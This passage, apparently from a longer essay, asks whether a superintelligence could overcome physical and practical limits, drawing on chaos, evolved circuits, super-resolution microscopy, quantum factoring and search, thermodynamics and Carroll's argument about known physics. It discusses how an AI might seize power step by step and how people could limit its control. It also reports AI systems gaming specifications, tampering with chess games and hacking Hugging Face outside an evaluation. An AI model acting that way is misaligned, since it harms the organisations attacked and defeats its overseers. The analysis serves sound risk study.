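Barak and Edelman also doubt that training can easily produce an AI that is good at pursuing long-term goals. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the attempt, only about 0.6 per cent of 100-step attempts succeed (0.95^100). An AI that is rewarded only at the end would rarely receive a reward to learn from. This obstacle is much smaller when someone can judge the steps along the way, for example from weekly sales figures.

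### Which goals need prediction

An agent needs to predict far ahead when it must commit to a plan before seeing the results and can't correct them afterwards. If it can watch the results and adjust, it only has to predict as far as its next correction.

| Goal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Say whether it will rain on a particular day next year | A forecast beyond the known limit |
| Cause a chosen event years later with a single message | A forecast of every important step in between |
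| Release an organism that nobody can recall | A forecast of its main effects |
| Keep an aircraft level in turbulence | Constant measurement and correction |
| Make a company grow for ten years | Short forecasts and regular correction |

Taking power could involve some goals that allow repeated attempts and others that must succeed the first time. An AI could earn money and recruit allies step by step, changing its approach whenever something failed. An open attack might allow no second attempt, because people could shut the AI down if the attack failed. The AI could prepare for almost anything its opponents might do, but it would need more resources.

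People who want to limit an AI's control over a chaotic system could restrict how often it observes and acts. In the balloon example, a pilot who may correct only every ten days instead of daily ends up about 500 times as far off course. To compensate, the pilot would need to measure the balloon's position 500 times more precisely, and better reasoning alone might not achieve that. The same restriction would make the AI less useful for any legitimate task that depends on quick corrections, such as flying an aircraft.

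## Which limits have been overcome by changing the conditions, and which have held

People have often called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. These cases partly test the claim that a clever enough agent can escape a limit by doing something new. In some, the known laws of physics had always allowed the result and nobody had noticed, while in others an agent broke rules that people had written.

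### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolved circuit that worked as a radio receiver. Layzell had wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors.

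A computer program evolved the designs by scoring a set of circuits, combining and altering the best ones, and repeating this over many generations. It tested every design on the real board, which it could rewire in under a thousandth of a second. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. But transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so at first the program would have had nothing to select. Layzell therefore also gave points for any strong output, even noise.

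Half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch let the circuit respond to very weak signals. Each test lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target rate, so the amplified signal didn't have to stay steady for long.

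The radio scored points without doing the task it was set. The circuits that did oscillate are better evidence that people can overlook what known physics allows. They did it without capacitors, though Bird and Layzell couldn't work out exactly how. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

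Artificial evolution involves no understanding of electronics, so an intelligent designer might find such tricks faster. But the program found these by testing real circuits. A designer working only from the simulation would have missed them, however well it reasoned, because the simulation left out whatever made the circuits work.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this story with 25 others. In one of those, researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to move in as many different ways as possible, and measured how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought a value of zero was impossible because a walker needs its feet, but this assumed that the robot would stay upright. After they removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot fell, it dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips, and its feet hardly touched the ground.

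### Seeing below the diffraction limit

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest distance between two details that a light microscope can separate:

d = λ / (2n sin α)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, n is the refractive index of the material between the lens and the specimen, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. Finer details spread light over wider angles, and if the lens doesn't collect that light, the details don't appear in the image. For green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens with n sin α = 1.4, d is about 180 nanometres, which biologists usually round to 200. Better lenses can't help much, because sin α is never more than 1.

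Electron microscopes, first built in the 1930s, avoid the limit by using electrons, which have a much shorter wavelength than visible light. But they normally require a vacuum, which kills living cells. Later methods used visible light to resolve details smaller than 200 nanometres, with the help of fluorescent dyes, which absorb light of one colour and give off another.

A single dye molecule appears in the microscope as a blur about 200 nanometres wide. If many molecules within that distance shine together, their blurs merge. Abbe's limit applies when the molecules all shine at once, and researchers found two ways to avoid that condition.

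Stefan Hell proposed in 1994 to surround the normal spot of light with a second, ring-shaped beam. The ring forces the molecules around the edge to release their energy at a wavelength that the detector ignores, so only those at the centre show up. The microscope then scans this smaller spot across the specimen. The width of the spot is roughly

d / √(1 + I/I_s)

where I is the intensity of the ring and I_s is the intensity that halves the fluorescence. With a ring 99 times as intense as I_s, the spot is ten times narrower, or about 18 nanometres.

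In 2006, several groups published another method, which switches on only a few scattered molecules at a time. If only one molecule shines within a blur, it must be near the centre, which a computer can estimate more accurately as more light arrives. For a blur with a standard deviation of 80 nanometres and 400 detected particles of light, the error is about 80/√400 = 4 nanometres. The microscope then switches on other molecules, and the computer combines thousands of images into one.

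Light still spreads out in both methods, so each molecule makes a blur as wide as Abbe calculated, and his formula still holds for an ordinary microscope. The new methods also have drawbacks, since intense light can damage a cell, and a living cell moves while the microscope collects thousands of images. Someone who noticed the loophole in 1873 could not have used it, because it requires lasers and dyes that researchers can switch on and off.

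### Factoring with a different kind of computer

A different kind of machine can also change which calculations are practical. The widely used code RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. No fast method for this is known on ordinary computers, although nobody has proved that none exists. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that takes only polynomial time on a quantum computer.

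The method uses a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it takes a number such as 2 and divides its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually only share a factor with the number being factored, but an ordinary computer can extract it quickly. If the first choice of starting number doesn't work, another soon will.

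An ordinary computer can do every step quickly for a number with hundreds of digits, except finding the length of the pattern. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can calculate the remainders for a combination of many powers at once. Reading the answer at this point would reveal only one remainder, at random. Each possible result has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of seeing that result. Before the answer is read, Shor's algorithm combines the amplitudes so that those of results unrelated to the pattern's length mostly cancel out.

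Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that a quantum computer would need about ten runs of roughly 760 million resource-intensive operations each to factor a 2,048-bit (617-digit) number. The usual formula for the best method on an ordinary computer gives very roughly 10^35 steps, which would take about three billion years at 10^18 steps a second.

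Quantum mechanics, which makes the faster method possible, was almost 70 years old in 1994. Like the new microscopes, the algorithm used known physics in a way nobody had thought of. It removed a limit people had inferred from ordinary computers, but quantum computers still have limits.

### Grover's algorithm and the square root

Shor's algorithm works because factoring has a hidden pattern. Suppose instead that the only way to find the right item among N is to check items. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only about (π/4) × √N.

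Grover's algorithm begins with an equal amplitude for every item. Each step reverses the sign of the correct item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the correct one gives −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. Reflection replaces each amplitude a with 2 × 1/4 − a, so the correct item's amplitude becomes 1 and the other three amplitudes become 0. The computer therefore finds the item after a single check. In a long list of N items, each step adds at most about 2/√N to the correct item's amplitude, so bringing it close to 1 takes on the order of √N steps.

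No quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list of N items in substantially fewer than √N checks, as *Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* (2008) explains. *Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) outlines the proof, which compares a real search with a fake one in which no item is marked. For the real search to succeed, its final state must differ clearly from the fake one's, wherever the marked item is. Summed over all N possible places, the squared differences between the two states total at most 4k² after k checks. Success requires a total proportional to N, so k must grow at least as fast as √N. The proof doesn't rule out a faster search that uses some pattern in the list.

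For 10^44 items, about a fifth of the number of legal chess positions, the square root is 10^22. The table compares the two kinds of search.

| Search of 10^44 items | Checks | Time at 10^18 checks a second | Time at a million checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on average | 5 × 10^43 | 1.6 × 10^18 years | 1.6 × 10^30 years |
| Grover's algorithm | 7.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 hours | 250 million years |

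The last column is more realistic for a quantum computer. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that one round of error correction takes a millionth of a second, and a single check would need many rounds. Adding machines helps less than it would in an ordinary search. If a million quantum computers each search a separate part of the list, each part is a million times shorter, but the search is only a thousand times faster and would still take 250,000 years.

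Grover's algorithm reduces a search through 2^128 keys to about 2^64 steps, but defenders can bring the number back to 2^128 by doubling the key length. Longer keys protect RSA much less, because the number of steps Shor's algorithm needs grows only polynomially with key length.

### Quantum computers in 2026

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could break RSA. The most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred qubits in March 2026, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Heat, vibration and other disturbances easily disrupt these physical qubits, so engineers spread information over several of them to make a more reliable logical qubit.

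The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number has fallen quickly. In 2025, Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* put it at under a million physical qubits running for less than a week. Cain and colleagues calculate that factoring such a number in 97 days might take 102,000 qubits made from single atoms, and that about 10,000 could break another common type of code. The design by Pappalardo and colleagues would factor a 2,048-bit number in 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits.

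These calculations are for machines that don't exist. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that each qubit goes about 100 years without one of the two main types of error, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If each went only an hour, their design would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of Pappalardo's group work for Alice & Bob, which is developing this type of qubit, and Cain and colleagues work for Oratomic, which is developing the atomic kind. Both groups therefore have an interest in showing that their approach is practical.

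Experiments are improving too. In October 2026, the company Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds in a memory test of its 98-qubit computer, Helios, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Google's Willow chip had 772 per million in comparable tests. In July, IBM (2026) announced a 15-minute calculation that used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, which are resource-intensive operations. IBM said ordinary computers couldn't practically simulate it. The factoring design needs 1,433 logical qubits and 760 million resource-intensive operations per run, each equivalent to several T gates. Quantinuum (2026) plans its first fully error-corrected computer for 2029.

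People have factored only small numbers with quantum hardware. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) lists experiments that factored 15 and 21, some of which used prior knowledge of the answer to simplify the calculation. *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) reports a much larger number, using measurements of a circuit's energy levels, but any phone can factor a six-digit number instantly. More than 30 years after Shor's discovery, engineers still haven't built a machine that can put it to practical use. Meanwhile, defenders have begun to adopt codes with no known fast quantum attack.

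### AI systems that left the rules

Some AI systems have got round a limit by breaking rules that people made. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. When the playground had no outer walls, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes over the hiders' barriers. This worked because the simulation let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

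Tricks that work in a simulation may fail outside it. A program practised the computer game Doom inside a neural network that imitated it. The program found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but the monsters in the real game don't have this weakness. An AI that plans with a faulty model of the world could likewise find an escape route that exists only in the model.

More recent cases involve language models trained to reason before they act. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts Palisade Research's 2025 finding that several such models, told to beat a much stronger chess program, sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents left the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation and together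 hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

These cases bear on whether an agent that could break the rules would do so. Conti and Caroland doubted that their students would cheat without permission, but some AI systems have broken the rules without being asked to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the leading AI companies still exploit flaws in their tasks, and do so more when they reason for longer. At least one model rarely did this in most of the tests, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. The chess and hacking cases also provide little evidence about superhuman ability, because people tamper with games and break into computers too.

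### Physical limits that have held

Nobody has built a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. Inventors tried so often that the Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine such designs. The conservation of energy also held when physicists later had a stronger reason to doubt it. Energy seemed to vanish in some radioactive decays, and around 1930 Niels Bohr was willing to accept that it really did. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle was carrying it away. Physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

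The speed of light has also held. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have covered 730 kilometres in 60 billionths of a second less than light would take. They later traced the discrepancy mainly to a badly connected cable.

The second law of thermodynamics, by contrast, follows from probability. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could have while looking the same from outside, and in an isolated system it almost never falls noticeably. For example, ten gas molecules will all be in the left half of a box about once in 1,000 observations (2^10 = 1,024). For 100 molecules, the chance is about one in 10^30, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10^19 molecules.

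In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could defeat the second law of thermodynamics by intelligence alone. It guards a door between two halves of a box of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One half becomes hot and the other cold, and an engine could run on the difference.

The answer that most physicists accept comes from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett. The being has to record what it sees, and eventually it must erase its memory to make room. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The number of possible states halves, so the memory's entropy falls, and the surroundings must take up at least as much entropy. At absolute temperature T, this means a minimum release of heat of

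k T ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. This is enough to cancel whatever the being gained from the information. In 2012 experimenters erased a bit stored in the position of a tiny bead and measured an amount of heat close to the minimum.

The same minimum applies to computers. Erasing one bit for each of 10^44 items would take 2.9 × 10^23 joules, more than 400 years of humanity's present energy use. But in 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can avoid most erasure by running its intermediate steps backwards, which takes extra time and memory. The minimum energy for erasing a bit still holds, but the energy a calculation needs depends on how the computer does it.

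### Carroll's argument that the laws of everyday matter are known

An undiscovered law of nature could still overturn some of these limits. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that such a law is very unlikely to matter for ordinary objects. He made the argument for a general audience in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) and in full in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing the laws of particles explains psychology or economics.

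Physicists' theory of the known particles and forces combines the Standard Model with Einstein's theory of gravity. It does not cover conditions where gravity is extremely strong. It is an effective field theory, which means it specifies the range of energies where it should work. Physicists have tested it in accelerators up to about 10^11 electronvolts per particle. Chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts, and even the nuclear reactions inside the Sun stay below 10^9.

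If the world follows this kind of theory, today's version could be wrong about everyday matter in two ways. The known particles might behave differently than physicists think, but any large difference within the tested range would probably have shown up. Or there might be unknown particles or forces. Carroll points out that any particle able to affect electrons can also be created by colliding electrons with their antiparticles, so accelerators should be able to produce it.

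Physicists at the European laboratory CERN measured how a heavy particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of lighter particle it can turn into. The result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, which is consistent with the three kinds already known. This rules out another particle of less than half the Z's mass that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves have almost no effect on daily life, since roughly one of the about 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with an atom.

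Heavier particles could exist, but they would have to be too rare around people to matter. Experiments show that any new force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between everyday objects is too weak to notice.

The blog post *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) objects that leading thinkers could have made the same claim at many times in history, including after Newton. The objection has some basis. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had almost certainly been shining for less than 500 million years. It has been shining for about 4.6 billion, because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about then. Kelvin did, however, allow for unknown sources of heat.

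Carroll answers that physicists couldn't tell from Newton's theory where it would fail, whereas they can with an effective field theory. His claim is therefore stronger than earlier ones, but it depends on quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events don't directly affect each other. Experiments have tested all three very accurately. Carroll accepts that one of them might still fail in some special arrangement of matter, such as a brain, though he sees little reason to expect it.

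A superintelligence could also go beyond everyday conditions by building an accelerator to look for new particles at higher energies. Carroll doubts these would be useful, because the ones physicists can still hope to find either barely interact with matter or decay within about 10^−21 seconds, in which light travels only a few thousandths of the width of an atom.

Even if Carroll is right, the known laws still allow new technologies. He says that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a practical use was arguably a particle called the pion, in 1947. Lasers, microchips and genetic engineering all came later, from new ways of using particles and forces that physicists already knew. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could break the laws of nature, but not that it could build things nobody has thought of.

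### The pattern and the bias in choosing cases

The limits that people have overcome depended on conditions such as a standard design, an imaging method, the use of an ordinary computer or a rule that people enforced, rather than on physical law. Each new method obeyed the known laws of physics and usually had limits of its own. The limits that have held follow from laws that physicists have tested in many settings.

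These examples are a poor guide to how often people overcome limits, because successes are much more memorable than failures. Suppose that people have proposed 1,000 limits and overcome 30 of them. If all 30 become famous, but only 10 of the other 970 do, then people will have overcome three quarters of the famous limits but only 3 per cent of all the limits proposed. Dharna and colleagues picked their 26 stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often AI systems find such solutions.

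The list of limits that have held has the opposite bias. People call something a law partly because it has survived, and they rename it when it fails. Nineteenth-century chemists considered the conservation of mass a law, but nuclear reactions can turn a measurable part of an object's mass into energy. A fairer test would take all the supposed limits in an old textbook and check what happened to each.

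Nobody yet knows whether some limits can be overcome. For example, decades of searching haven't produced a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure, but no known law forbids one. A more intelligent researcher might find such a material or prove that none can exist.
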